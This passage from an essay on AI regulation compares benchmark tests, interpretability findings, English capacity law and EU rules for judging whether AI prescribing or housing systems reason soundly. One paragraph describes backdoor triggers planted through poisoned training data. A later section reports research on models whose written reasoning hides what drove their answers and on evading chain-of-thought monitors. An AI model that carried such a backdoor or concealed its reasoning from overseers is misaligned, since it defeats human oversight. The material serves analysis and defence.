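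Lazar, who worked on both of these papers, has since argued that this line of research is too pessimistic. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examine a different test, MoReBench, for which philosophers wrote marking schemes for moral dilemmas. Strong models had scored only about 60% to 75% when they wrote free-form answers. When Zhu and Lazar had models write marking schemes instead, those from three frontier models covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included. They also judged that 44% of the philosophers' 11,450 criteria were too specific under the benchmark's own rules. After they had these criteria rewritten, the models' average score for the original free-form answers rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

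The reply shows that a low score can come from a bad marking scheme, but it is less convincing as evidence of good moral reasoning. A language model, GPT-5.4, decided which criteria were too specific and drafted the new versions, and another model reviewed them. In the scheme-writing task, a very small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, covered 81% of the philosophers' points, almost as much as the best models. This suggests that the task mostly measures the ability to list considerations, and a system can list a consideration without using it when it decides. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model which does well on structured dilemmas may fail in messier settings, which is where Kilov and colleagues found the problem. They cite work in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%. They also say that their results don't settle whether models make their judgements for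 the right reasons.

### Hard questions and easy ones

We can use a crash test to predict how a car will perform in gentler crashes only if we know which crashes are gentler. Examiners similarly set people difficult questions and assume that anyone who can answer them can also answer easy ones. There is now good evidence that this assumption fails for AI systems.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the names, order or layout but need the same ability. The researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, and asked every model each question six times.

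The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, 16 right answers in all. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was only 6.6 percentage points behind Astra on a single try but scored 63.0% on the 16-answer measure.

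Some of this drop comes from small error rates adding up, so the pattern of failures is more informative. Failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others, whereas a model that lacked the ability altogether should fail most of them. For the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one question, and the model got the other three right every time. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three questions had only 11 failures in 324 attempts, so a regulator who had tested only those would have had little warning.

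Individual people got only 90.8% of the original questions right, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores. Kelly and colleagues didn't give people the variants, but if a person's errors were independent, someone with that accuracy would get all four questions in a family right only about 68% of the time. Inconsistency alone therefore doesn't show that a system lacks understanding. Also, about 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, and a model can reason well about a picture it has misread. The clearest signs of a shortcut are in the 8% of wrong answers where the model gave the solution to a well-known puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and overlooked the changed detail.

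The most important finding for deployment decisions is that people and models have difficulty with different tasks. Across 19 types of task, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models were weak at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people. The exact figure depends on a set of questions that the researchers wrote to make models fail. Even so, examiners of a prescribing system who concentrate on the cases that challenge doctors could miss failures on cases so easy that nobody thought to include them.

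### What researchers have found inside models

A model might answer three related questions correctly and fail a fourth because it uses different mechanisms for questions that look alike to a person. Beckmann and Queloz give this idea some support. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, based on a model's internal structures for concepts, facts and principles.

Conceptual understanding means having one internal pattern for a thing, however it appears. The main example is Claude 3 Sonnet's pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge.

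To understand the state of the world, a model must also connect such concepts into facts and keep the facts up to date. The best evidence that a model can do this comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Discs change colour when the opponent traps them, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square. Other researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the board from the model's internal activity, and the probes recovered all 64 squares almost perfectly. When these researchers altered the model's internal record of a disc, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. The model also predicted legal moves in games that began with a certain opening, even though its developers had withheld all such games, about a quarter of all possible games, from its training.

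At the top is principled understanding, which means having a rule that covers a whole class of facts. Researchers trained a very small model on additions that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock, so that 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The model first memorised the examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers took the model apart and found that it had learnt to treat numbers as rotations of a circle. To add *a* and *b*, it gives every possible answer *c* a score that is roughly

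score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

where the sum runs over five values of *k*. When *c* is 13, *a* + *b* − *c* is exactly 113, so every cosine is 1 and the score is as high as it can be. With *k* = 1 alone, the neighbouring answer 14 would score 0.998, which is too close for comfort. Larger values of *k* separate neighbours better but also produce false peaks elsewhere, and adding the five together leaves one clear winner.

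Anyone who knows this mechanism has a reason to expect the small model to answer untested sums correctly, much as Newton's law lets us predict what the car will do. If a regulator understood equally well how a prescribing system detects drug interactions, it could make some predictions about how the system would handle drugs that don't exist yet.

The inference is seldom this straightforward for large models, because they run many mechanisms of varying quality at once. To add 36 and 59, one Claude model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the final digit. In tests of logic, researchers found a mechanism that handles the form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to its content can outweigh it, making the model less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises. Even Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal representation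 of the board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because cruder rules are good enough by then.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that broad success in tests can't show whether a model relies on unifying principles or on many shortcuts. This supports the case against trusting scores alone, but it also weakens the case for trusting internal evidence, because a sound mechanism predicts behaviour only where the model uses it. An inspector who found the model's internal Othello board halfway through a game would have been too confident about how the model would play the ending. Similarly, before expecting good decisions from a system with an internal model of drug interactions, a regulator would need to know when that model controls the decision and when something cruder does.

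### Wider and harder tests

In reply, defenders of task testing take a functionalist view, defining understanding by what it enables a system to do. They argue that if understanding affects behaviour, some test can detect the effect, so a test that is too narrow should be widened.

Much of the evidence in this debate favours those who would rely on better behavioural tests. Kilov and colleagues found the models' weakness by writing better scenarios, without looking inside any model. Kelly and colleagues found inconsistency by repeating and varying questions. The roadmap's proposals are also tests of behaviour, even though Haas and colleagues want to learn about the reasons behind it. A health regulator could adopt the same methods now. It could check that changing a patient's kidney function changes the dose and that changing the patient's surname has no effect. To prepare for future drugs,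 it could invent some, describe how the body breaks them down, and check whether the system works out the interactions. A system with only a memorised list of drug pairs would fail, and so would assistant B, which ignored interactions.

Regulators can also reduce the share of cases that fall outside the test, without deciding whether the system understands anything. They could require the prescribing system to refer any case involving a drug that wasn't in the test to a doctor. For less obvious changes, Shakhovska and colleagues built a monitor that detects when incoming cases no longer resemble earlier ones, without needing the right answers. Using it to decide when a system should abstain reduced errors by 28%.

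The reply works less well as the number of possible combinations grows. If only 30 yes-or-no facts about a patient bear on a renewal, there are more than a billion combinations, and a test of 30,000 cases covers at most 0.003% of them. That is enough while the mix of patients stays the same, because the sample reflects that mix. If the mix changes, the system may often receive combinations that were too rare to appear in the test. Testers can vary the facts they think of, one or two at a time, but they must assume that the system treats untested combinations similarly. That assumption is about the system's mechanism, so evidence from inside the system could support or undermine it.

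The reply fails when a fault depends on a trigger that nobody would guess. Someone who tampers with training data can train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears in its input. Shakhovska and colleagues point out that such a trigger is a real example of their inactive input *v*. If the phrase is any four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possibilities, so testers can't realistically find it by trying phrases. Inspecting the model might reveal it. In the simplest models, an inspector can read the weight on each input. But a large language model stores far more concepts than it has artificial neurons, and the concepts overlap, so an inspector with full access could still miss the trigger.

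## The case for testing how a decision is reached, drawn from capacity law

English law requires doctors to judge whether a patient can decide about an operation for herself. They can't look inside her brain to see whether she understands it, so they judge mainly by talking to her. On the view drawn from this law, regulators should give AI systems a process test, which checks whether a person or system used the relevant considerations to reach a decision, and not only whether the decision was right. For example, a prescribing system would have to refuse an unsafe renewal because the patient's kidneys were failing, not because of some detail that happened to go with failing kidneys in the test cases. The *Nature* roadmap on moral competence rests on the same idea.

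Decision-making capacity is a person's legal ability to make a particular decision for themselves at a particular time. If a patient lacks it, other people decide for her, based on what they judge to be her best interests.

### Status, outcome and function

The current capacity law of England and Wales grew out of a review by the Law Commission, a public body that recommends legal reforms. The Commission's 1991 consultation paper, *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision-Making*, describes three approaches to judging capacity.

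The status approach judges capacity by what kind of person someone is. For example, a rule that nobody under 18 may vote applies to every 17-year-old, however well informed. The Commission accepted that such rules are convenient where a rough line is good enough, but considered it a gross oversimplification to rule that no patient on a long-stay geriatric ward can make a will.

Under the outcome approach, an assessor judges a person's capacity by what the person decides. If the decision conflicts with the assessor's own values or with conventional wisdom, the assessor concludes that the person wasn't capable of making it.

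The functional approach goes by how the person reaches the decision. The assessor asks whether she understands its general nature and likely consequences, and whether she can communicate it. (This is a different sense of the word from the functionalist view of understanding mentioned earlier.)

The three approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same man. In *Re C*, a case from the 1990s, C had schizophrenia, was detained in a high-security hospital and believed he was a world-class surgeon. When his foot became gangrenous, he refused an amputation that might have saved his life, saying he would rather die with two feet than live with one. His status and his choice both counted against him. The judge instead asked whether C could take in, believe and weigh the information, decided that he could, and upheld the refusal. According to *Mental capacity* (2018), a review for psychiatrists,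 C's treatment with antibiotics succeeded.

In its 1995 final report, the Commission recommended the functional approach. The legal scholar Sam Boyle, in *Is the Wisdom of a Person's Decision Relevant to Their Capacity*, quotes its reasons for rejecting the status and outcome approaches. Judging by status did not fit the aim of encouraging people to make whatever decisions they could, and judging by outcome "penalises individuality and demands conformity at the expense of personal autonomy". According to The Small Places, a blog on this area of law, the Commission also chose the functional approach because most consultation respondents supported it and most established tests in English law already used it.

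### The Mental Capacity Act 2005

Parliament put the Commission's recommendations into the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Under section 1, everyone is presumed to have capacity until someone shows otherwise. A person may not be treated as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her have failed, and an unwise decision alone is not grounds for treating her that way.

Under section 2, a person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain makes her unable to take the decision. The impairment can be temporary. An assessor may not infer incapacity merely from her age, appearance, or a condition that might lead people to make unjustified assumptions about her. Courts decide on the balance of probabilities, so incapacity has to be more likely than not.

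Under section 3, to make a decision a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, and communicate the result. If she can't do one of these, she is unable to make the decision. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, or of not deciding at all. Assessors have to explain it in a way that suits her, with simple language or pictures if necessary, and she only has to remember it for long enough to choose. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) call this a functional test because it concerns "the decision-making process itself". They treat failure to communicate as a residual category, which doesn't include people who can blink to answer yes or no.

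The law's test therefore includes understanding, but of a modest kind. A patient doesn't need a doctor's knowledge of her operation. Her assessor judges her understanding from what she says and does, without a theory of meaning or a view about consciousness. In that respect a capacity assessment is more like Turing's oral examination than an inspection of the brain. The practice also weakens the argument that officials can't apply a standard of understanding until philosophers define one, since doctors routinely apply this one, whether or not they do so consistently.

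### Right decisions for bad reasons

A regulator that checks only whether a system's answers are right is using something like the outcome approach that the Law Commission rejected. *Mental capacity* gives an example of what that approach can miss. A severely depressed woman of 42 agreed to electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), which her doctors thought was the best treatment for her. She told a junior doctor that she had heard ECT might kill her, and that she was agreeing because she deserved to die. Her decision matched the doctors' recommendation, so a check of the outcome alone would have found nothing wrong. The doctors concluded that they couldn't rely on her agreement, and gave her ECT under the Mental Health Act, which has its own safeguards.

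Boyle quotes an English judge who made the same point about money in the 2003 case *Masterman-Lister v Brutton*. The judge said that a person may lack the capacity to manage his affairs even if he has made wise decisions and taken good advice.

However, the Commission's reason for rejecting outcome tests doesn't apply to a prescribing system. It wanted to protect people whose values differ from their doctors', and a prescribing system's unusual answers about kidney disease don't need that protection. The evidence differs too. A doctor who thinks a refusal unwise is judging one decision by her own values, whereas the random test that Nessler and colleagues propose covers hundreds or thousands of decisions, and pharmacologists would agree on most of the answers.

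The comparison still has some force because a system can reach right answers by a faulty method that may cause errors later. Suppose a prescribing system approves every renewal from a certain kidney clinic. The clinic's specialists have always checked the doses, so the system has been right each time. If the specialists leave, it will keep approving renewals that nobody has checked.

A process test can't ignore outcomes. In an example Boyle borrows from Natalie Banner, you tell a man waiting to cross the road that a lorry is ignoring the red lights. He seems to understand, then steps in front of it. He might have had a reason, but his action is evidence that he failed to use what you told him. English judges have disagreed about whether such evidence is admissible. In 2015, one held that the outcome of a decision is irrelevant to capacity. Boyle thinks this is a mistake, and his reading fits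 the Act's wording better than the judge's does. The Act forbids a finding of incapacity *merely* because a decision is unwise, which he takes to leave room for counting the decision as one piece of evidence.

In practice, an odd decision often prompts the assessment. Boyle cites research suggesting that doctors assume patients who accept treatment have capacity and assess those who refuse it. Two patients with the same abilities can therefore end up with different legal powers. A regulator who copied this habit would examine a system's reasons only when its answer looked wrong, and would never discover why the system approved the kidney clinic's renewals. The regulator should also examine some cases that the system got right.

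### Scoring the interview

In 1988 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso tried to make these assessments more systematic by proposing that a patient needs four abilities. The Law Commission's consultation paper describes how an assessor would check each one.

The patient shows that she can express a choice by saying what she wants, and saying it again when the assessor repeats the question several minutes later. She shows understanding by putting the information into her own words. She shows appreciation by recognizing how the information applies to her. A man who knows that treatments for schizophrenia exist but can't accept that he has the illness won't see that they concern him. The patient shows reasoning by naming the main factors in her decision and how much each one matters, and the assessor checks whether her choice reflects them.

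The Act does not list appreciation or reasoning as separate abilities. According to *Mental capacity*, the Commission dealt with appreciation through the phrase about using and weighing information, and weighing information is hard to separate from reasoning rationally in practice.

Grisso and Appelbaum later turned the model into an interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T). The interviewer describes the patient's disorder, the recommended treatment, and its risks and benefits, then asks a fixed set of questions. Each item earns 0, 1 or 2 points, up to a total of 6 for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. The reasoning items cover whether the patient mentions consequences, compares the options, works out how each would affect her daily life, and makes a choice that follows from what she has said.

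The assessor doesn't add the four scores together, and there is no pass mark. A patient with full marks for understanding might still lack capacity because she cannot apply any of the information to herself. The assessor has to decide whether the scores are good enough for the decision at hand.

Trained interviewers agree closely on the scores. Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi (1997), in *The MacCAT-T*, compared 40 hospital patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder with 40 people from the community. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, raters reached 0.99 for understanding, 0.91 for reasoning and 0.87 for appreciation. Cairns and colleagues (2005), in *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients*, tested the final yes-or-no judgement. Two interviewers saw each of 55 patients separately, between one and seven days apart, with the MacCAT-T as a guide.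 The study measured their agreement with a statistic called kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of patients on whom the interviewers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on whom they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.82. If each interviewer found half the patients capable, so that *p*ₑ was 0.5, this would mean agreement on 91% of patients.

These figures are impressive for a judgement about somebody's thinking, and they are the best evidence that officials could apply a process test consistently. But two interviewers can agree about what a patient said and both be wrong about what drove her decision. *Mental capacity* cites research on a small group of patients with anorexia nervosa, many of whom passed the MacCAT-T although the illness was seriously harming them. They could describe their condition and reason about it, but the anorexia had effectively become part of their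 personality.

Assessors who work without a structured interview have more room for bias. The Law Commission cites American and Australian research suggesting that doctors are more willing to find capacity in patients who agree to treatment. The Commission also worried that the model itself could let a doctor demand a full grasp of technical details, or call a patient's reasoning defective only because the doctor wouldn't take the same risk.

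### Must a patient believe her doctors?

The courts recently had to decide how far an assessor may go in that direction. Sudiksha Thirumalesh was 19 and had a rare, incurable disease that was destroying her organs. She was in intensive care on a ventilator, but was fully conscious and could speak through a voice box. Her doctors in Birmingham thought she was close to death and wanted to move her to palliative care. She refused to accept this. She said she wanted to "die trying to live", and hoped to try an experimental treatment in North America.

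Two psychiatrists assessed Sudiksha and concluded that she had capacity, though one had concluded the opposite in a first report, written before he met her. In August 2023 Mrs Justice Roberts disagreed with them both. She held that Sudiksha couldn't use or weigh what her doctors had told her because she didn't believe it. Sudiksha had no recognised psychiatric illness, but the judge found that she had an impairment of the mind. According to Viggers's *The functional test for capacity*, the ruling attributed this impairment to the trauma of her long stay in intensive care and her inability to contemplate her prognosis. Sudiksha's disbelief therefore counted against her twice, as a failure to weigh the information and as a sign of an impairment.

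She died in September 2023. Her parents appealed, and in July 2024 the Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in *Hemachandran and Thirumalesh v University Hospitals Birmingham*. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity*, by a barrister who represented the charity Mind in the appeal, reproduces much of the judgment. The hospital had argued that a patient who rejects true information will base her decision on false information, and so doesn't understand what she is deciding. It relied on a 2007 ruling that nobody understands information they don't believe. Lady Justice King traced that statement to a misreading of an earlier case, in which the court had said only that disbelief *may* indicate a lack of capacity.

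King decided that the Act contains no separate requirement of belief. If "belief" means the same as understanding, using and weighing, the word adds nothing. If it means something more, assessors who ask about it will be applying a test that Parliament didn't enact. Disbelief is still relevant, since a patient who rejects what her doctors say may not understand it, but the assessor has to find out whether she does. The court didn't decide whether Sudiksha would have passed the test if the judge had applied it properly. Because the court set aside the judge's ruling, the law presumes that she had capacity until she died. The hospital did not appeal further.

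Testers of AI systems could easily make the mistake that King corrected, by concluding that a model has missed something because its answer to a moral dilemma or a housing application differs from that of a panel of experts. The model may have taken account of everything the panel did and given one factor more weight. To find out, testers would have to change that factor and see how the model responds.

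For prescriptions, though, regulators shouldn't copy the ruling's tolerance of disagreement. Sudiksha was entitled to reject the medical consensus because the life at stake was her own. A system that detects a well-established drug interaction and then discounts it would endanger someone else, however thoroughly it had weighed the evidence.

### The objection from the United Nations committee

The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the UN treaty on disability rights, thinks functional tests should be abolished. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee objects that authorities apply the tests in a way that discriminates against disabled people. It also objects that the tests rely on an assessor being able to "accurately assess the inner-workings of the human mind", and that anyone who fails loses a basic right. The committee wants governments to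 help people make their own decisions. If nobody can establish what a person wants, it says others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on their own view of her interests.

The wording of the Act gives some support to the charge of discrimination. Section 2 applies only to people with an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, so someone who weighs information just as badly but has no such condition keeps the right to decide. *Towards the Next Generation of Law* (2022) observes that the idea that capacity law is inherently discriminatory developed entirely after the Law Commission's 1995 report.

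*Mental capacity* replies that the treaty doesn't directly criticise functional tests, and that the Act already requires assessors to help people decide. That is a fair reading of the treaty, but the committee's General Comment explicitly criticises those tests. Boyle cites a review which found that every law reform body in the English-speaking world to consider the committee's view had declined to adopt it. All of them kept some form of decision-making on behalf of others, with a capacity test to determine when it applies. The committee's position therefore has little support among reformers, though that doesn't show it is wrong.

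Boyle gives a better answer when he accepts part of the criticism. He regards a finding of capacity as partly a moral and political judgement about how much ability a person needs before others must leave her alone. An assessor who admits this doesn't have to claim to read minds. She observes what the patient can do and compares it with the law's rough standard for how much is enough. The observation can still mislead her, as it seems to have done with the anorexia patients.

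The committee's complaint about discrimination doesn't obviously apply to a prescribing system, which loses no right if it fails. But the committee's doubts about assessing a mind from outside are, if anything, stronger for such a system, because a psychiatrist assessing a patient has a lifetime's experience of how people's reasons relate to their actions, and nobody has comparable experience of how a language model's words relate to what it does.

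### Why the presumption shouldn't carry over

Several of the Act's rules have the wrong effect when applied to AI, because capacity law protects a person's power over her own life, while a deployment decision gives a system power over other people's lives.

The presumption of capacity is the part of capacity law that most clearly doesn't carry over to AI systems. If an assessor wrongly finds that a patient lacks capacity, the patient loses control of her own body, and the law accepts some unwise decisions to avoid this. If a regulator wrongly rejects an AI prescribing system, the system suffers no such loss. Patients may lose a quicker or cheaper service, and that loss matters, but it's a reason to test the system promptly rather than to presume that it works. The developer should have to show that the system is fit for the job.

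The standard of proof should change for the same reason. Under the balance of probabilities standard, a regulator would approve a system that was 51% likely to be safe enough. A random test of the kind described earlier can limit the chance of passing an inadequate system to 5%.

Testers also should not give an AI system the help that capacity assessors owe a patient. Appelbaum and Grisso advise assessors to bring out a patient's best performance by seeing her in familiar surroundings, explaining things again if she is confused, and repeating the interview on another day. This is right when the purpose is to find out whether she *can* decide. But a clinic's staff won't rephrase every renewal request until the prescribing system gets it right, so testers should use the records as they arrive, including the muddled ones.

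Capacity is specific to a decision and a time, and this part of the law does carry over to AI systems. A patient may be able to choose a meal but not an operation, or may be lucid on Monday and confused on Thursday. Similarly, we can infer little about how a system handles pregnancy, or what its next version will do, from evidence that it weighs kidney function properly. But a doctor who assesses capacity is usually concerned with one patient's decision, whereas a regulator approves a system for thousands of decisions, so one good interview is not enough to justify approval.

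Process tests could help most with decisions that have no agreed right answer. Capacity law developed for choices like this, where a judge can't mark a refusal of treatment right or wrong but can ask what the patient took into account. Similarly, housing officers who disagree about which family should come first may well agree that disability, overcrowding and time on the waiting list matter and that an applicant's surname doesn't. A regulator could test whether an AI system responds to the considerations the officers agree matter.

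### Does a model's stated reasoning show how it decided?

A regulator could copy a capacity assessment by interviewing the system, and many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. But several experiments have found that models' written explanations are often unfaithful, meaning they don't reflect what produced the answer.

For example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked a Claude model how it had added 36 and 59. It said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as schools teach. The sum was right and the explanation was a good one, but the model had used a different method that relied partly on estimating.

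A team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen measured the problem more systematically in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the change, and the team checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Unfaithful explanations were longer on average than faithful ones, so a regulator couldn't treat thoroughness as evidence of faithfulness.

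The hints were artificial, but models also rationalise without them. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and supported each answer with a plausible argument. By their measure, this happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The rate therefore varies greatly between models and between tests. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so a regulator would need to measure the rate again for the system it is assessing.

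Written reasoning is more informative when the model can't do the task without it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues distinguish explanations that rationalise an answer from reasoning a model needs to compute one. On harder tasks, models needed substantial help to hide what they were doing. A model can take a hint without written reasoning, which may be why the models in the Anthropic experiment rarely mentioned doing so. Much of a prescribing system's work wouldn't need written reasoning either. A model can approve a routine renewal without writing anything down, so an explanation attached to that approval deserves little trust.

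People don't reliably report their own reasoning either. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked why. Capacity assessors depend on the same sort of self-report. The law can tolerate the resulting errors partly because the presumption of capacity makes most of them favour the patient's freedom. A regulator assessing an AI system has no comparable safeguard.

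But a regulator can do something that no psychiatrist can. When it varies one fact in a case, as in the tests described earlier, it can compare the explanations as well as the decisions. Suppose testers take 200 renewals and worsen the patient's kidney function enough that the dose ought to fall. These invented results show what they might find:

| | Explanation mentions kidneys | Explanation doesn't | Total |
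|---|---|---|---|
| Dose falls | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Dose stays the same | 45 | 5 | 50 |

Someone who read only the explanations would think the system had considered the kidneys in 165 of the 200 cases. In 45 of those 165, or 27%, it mentioned them but prescribed the old dose anyway. In another 30 cases it lowered the dose without saying why, which would make its decisions harder for a doctor to check but wouldn't harm the patient. Judging by its decisions, kidney function changed the dose in 75% of cases, which is the figure that matters for safety. The explanations are still useful because if one keeps mentioning a clinic's name, testers can vary that name next.

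This kind of testing shows which facts affect a decision and by how much, but people still have to decide how much each fact should count. For example, a system for allocating housing could respond to disability, overcrowding and waiting time, ignore surnames, and still give a year on the waiting list more weight than a child's asthma.

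## The case for keeping some decisions with humans whatever the score

Suppose the housing authority settles how much each fact should count, and its system then passes every test of accuracy and process. A family the system turns down might still object that no person decided their case. On this view, some decisions should stay with humans however well a system performs, so a better test wouldn't answer the objection. Many doctors think this about medicine. "Physicians have to be in the loop," the head of the American Medical Association, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), and Utah's medical board has objected to the state's AI prescribing pilots.

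The view rests on separate arguments about answerability, reasons and authority, and they don't all apply to the same decisions.

### Answerability, reasons and authority

According to the argument from answerability, a decision that can seriously harm someone needs a person who will face consequences for making it badly. If a doctor prescribes carelessly, her patient can sue her and her licensing board can suspend her. Nobody can do either to a language model, because it has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose. A developer can retrain it after a mistake, but that repairs the model rather than punishing it.

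A better understanding of the job wouldn't change this, because a system with a flawless internal model of pharmacology would still have nothing to lose. The argument requires only someone the law can punish, and a legislature can arrange that without a theory of mind. Punishment usually works by being unpleasant, but courts also fine companies, which have no experiences.

The argument from reasons is that a decision-maker owes the people affected an explanation and should be able to respond to what they say. If an officer tells a family that she treated their overcrowding as temporary, they can show her that it isn't. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who can't see why a decision went against them can't challenge it. The Austrian government manual *Enlightenment 4.0*, from the Sozialministerium,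 adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

It is less clear whether this argument depends on understanding. If the family needs only accurate reasons and reconsideration when they supply new facts, a system could in principle provide both. It would have to use the relevant considerations reliably and give explanations that match how it decided, which current models often fail to do. But some people think the family is owed the attention of someone who knows what it is like to lose a home. A legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, connects European data protection law with human dignity and says the law protects people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". This version of the argument seems to require conscious understanding, or even a human decision-maker, and no available test could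 show that a system qualifies.

The argument from authority holds whether or not an AI system understands what it is deciding. A law professor may know more law than a judge and predict her rulings perfectly, but only the judge can send someone to prison, because a legal system that the public broadly accepts has appointed her. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, calls this legitimacy and argues that it is becoming scarce now that AI produces competent-looking judgements at almost no cost. He thinks an institution can use only so much AI judgement before the public stops treating its decisions as authoritative. One sign of this would be how many people choose a human-only service when they have the option. If he is right, a legislature might one day be able to give a machine some of a judge's authority, but a high test score couldn't do so by itself.

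### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree. The text, in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it with safeguards, or where the person has explicitly consented. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

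The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records. A European clinic that let a system renew prescriptions with no doctor involved would probably need each patient's explicit consent, or a law justified by a substantial public interest.

Article 22 therefore reserves no decision absolutely for humans. It also leaves open how much a human must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. An officer who approves 300 recommendations a day without reading them has barely taken part in each decision. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in 2023 by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Courts still have to decide how heavy that reliance must be.

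Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed moving away from a general ban, according to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels and opposes the idea. An early draft from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, seemed to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will probably settle its own in February 2027. The present article applies until they agree on a text.

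*Article 14* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive that check for policing and border control where they consider it disproportionate.

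Outside biometric identification, Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a human to check each result. Oversight has to suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, so one person watching a screen of summary figures might be enough for some systems. It also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers have to catch, so a company could give them excellent controls and never find out whether they use them well.

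Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers most of the sensitive uses listed in the AI Act, but it doesn't entitle anyone to a human decision or a reversal. It also doesn't specify how a housing authority should explain the output of a system whose workings nobody can follow. *The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* counts this among the problems of public administration that the Act doesn't directly address.

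It isn't clear that anyone can use this right yet. The amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* does not delay Article 86, which on paper has therefore applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

The argument from authority has the weakest legal support in the Act. The Act classifies systems that help judges research and apply the law as high-risk, which means they are allowed under certain conditions. The requirement that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity" appears only in the preamble, in Recital 61. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties of their own.

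### Can a human reviewer make results worse?

All of this assumes that human involvement does some good, or at least no harm. In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors challenged that assumption in the medical journal *JAMA*. Their article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argues that in cognitive work such as diagnosis and prescribing, AI alone will probably give better care than doctors, with or without AI's help. They write that keeping humans in the loop to correct the AI's errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". If they are right, mandatory physician oversight would harm patients.

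Simple arithmetic explains how this could happen. Let *e* be the share of decisions the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of right decisions that she wrongly overturns. Then

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Suppose she corrects half of the system's errors and overturns 1% of its right decisions. In 10,000 prescription renewals, the results would be:

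| System's error rate | Errors without the reviewer | Errors with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 345 |
| 1% | 100 | 149 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 105 |
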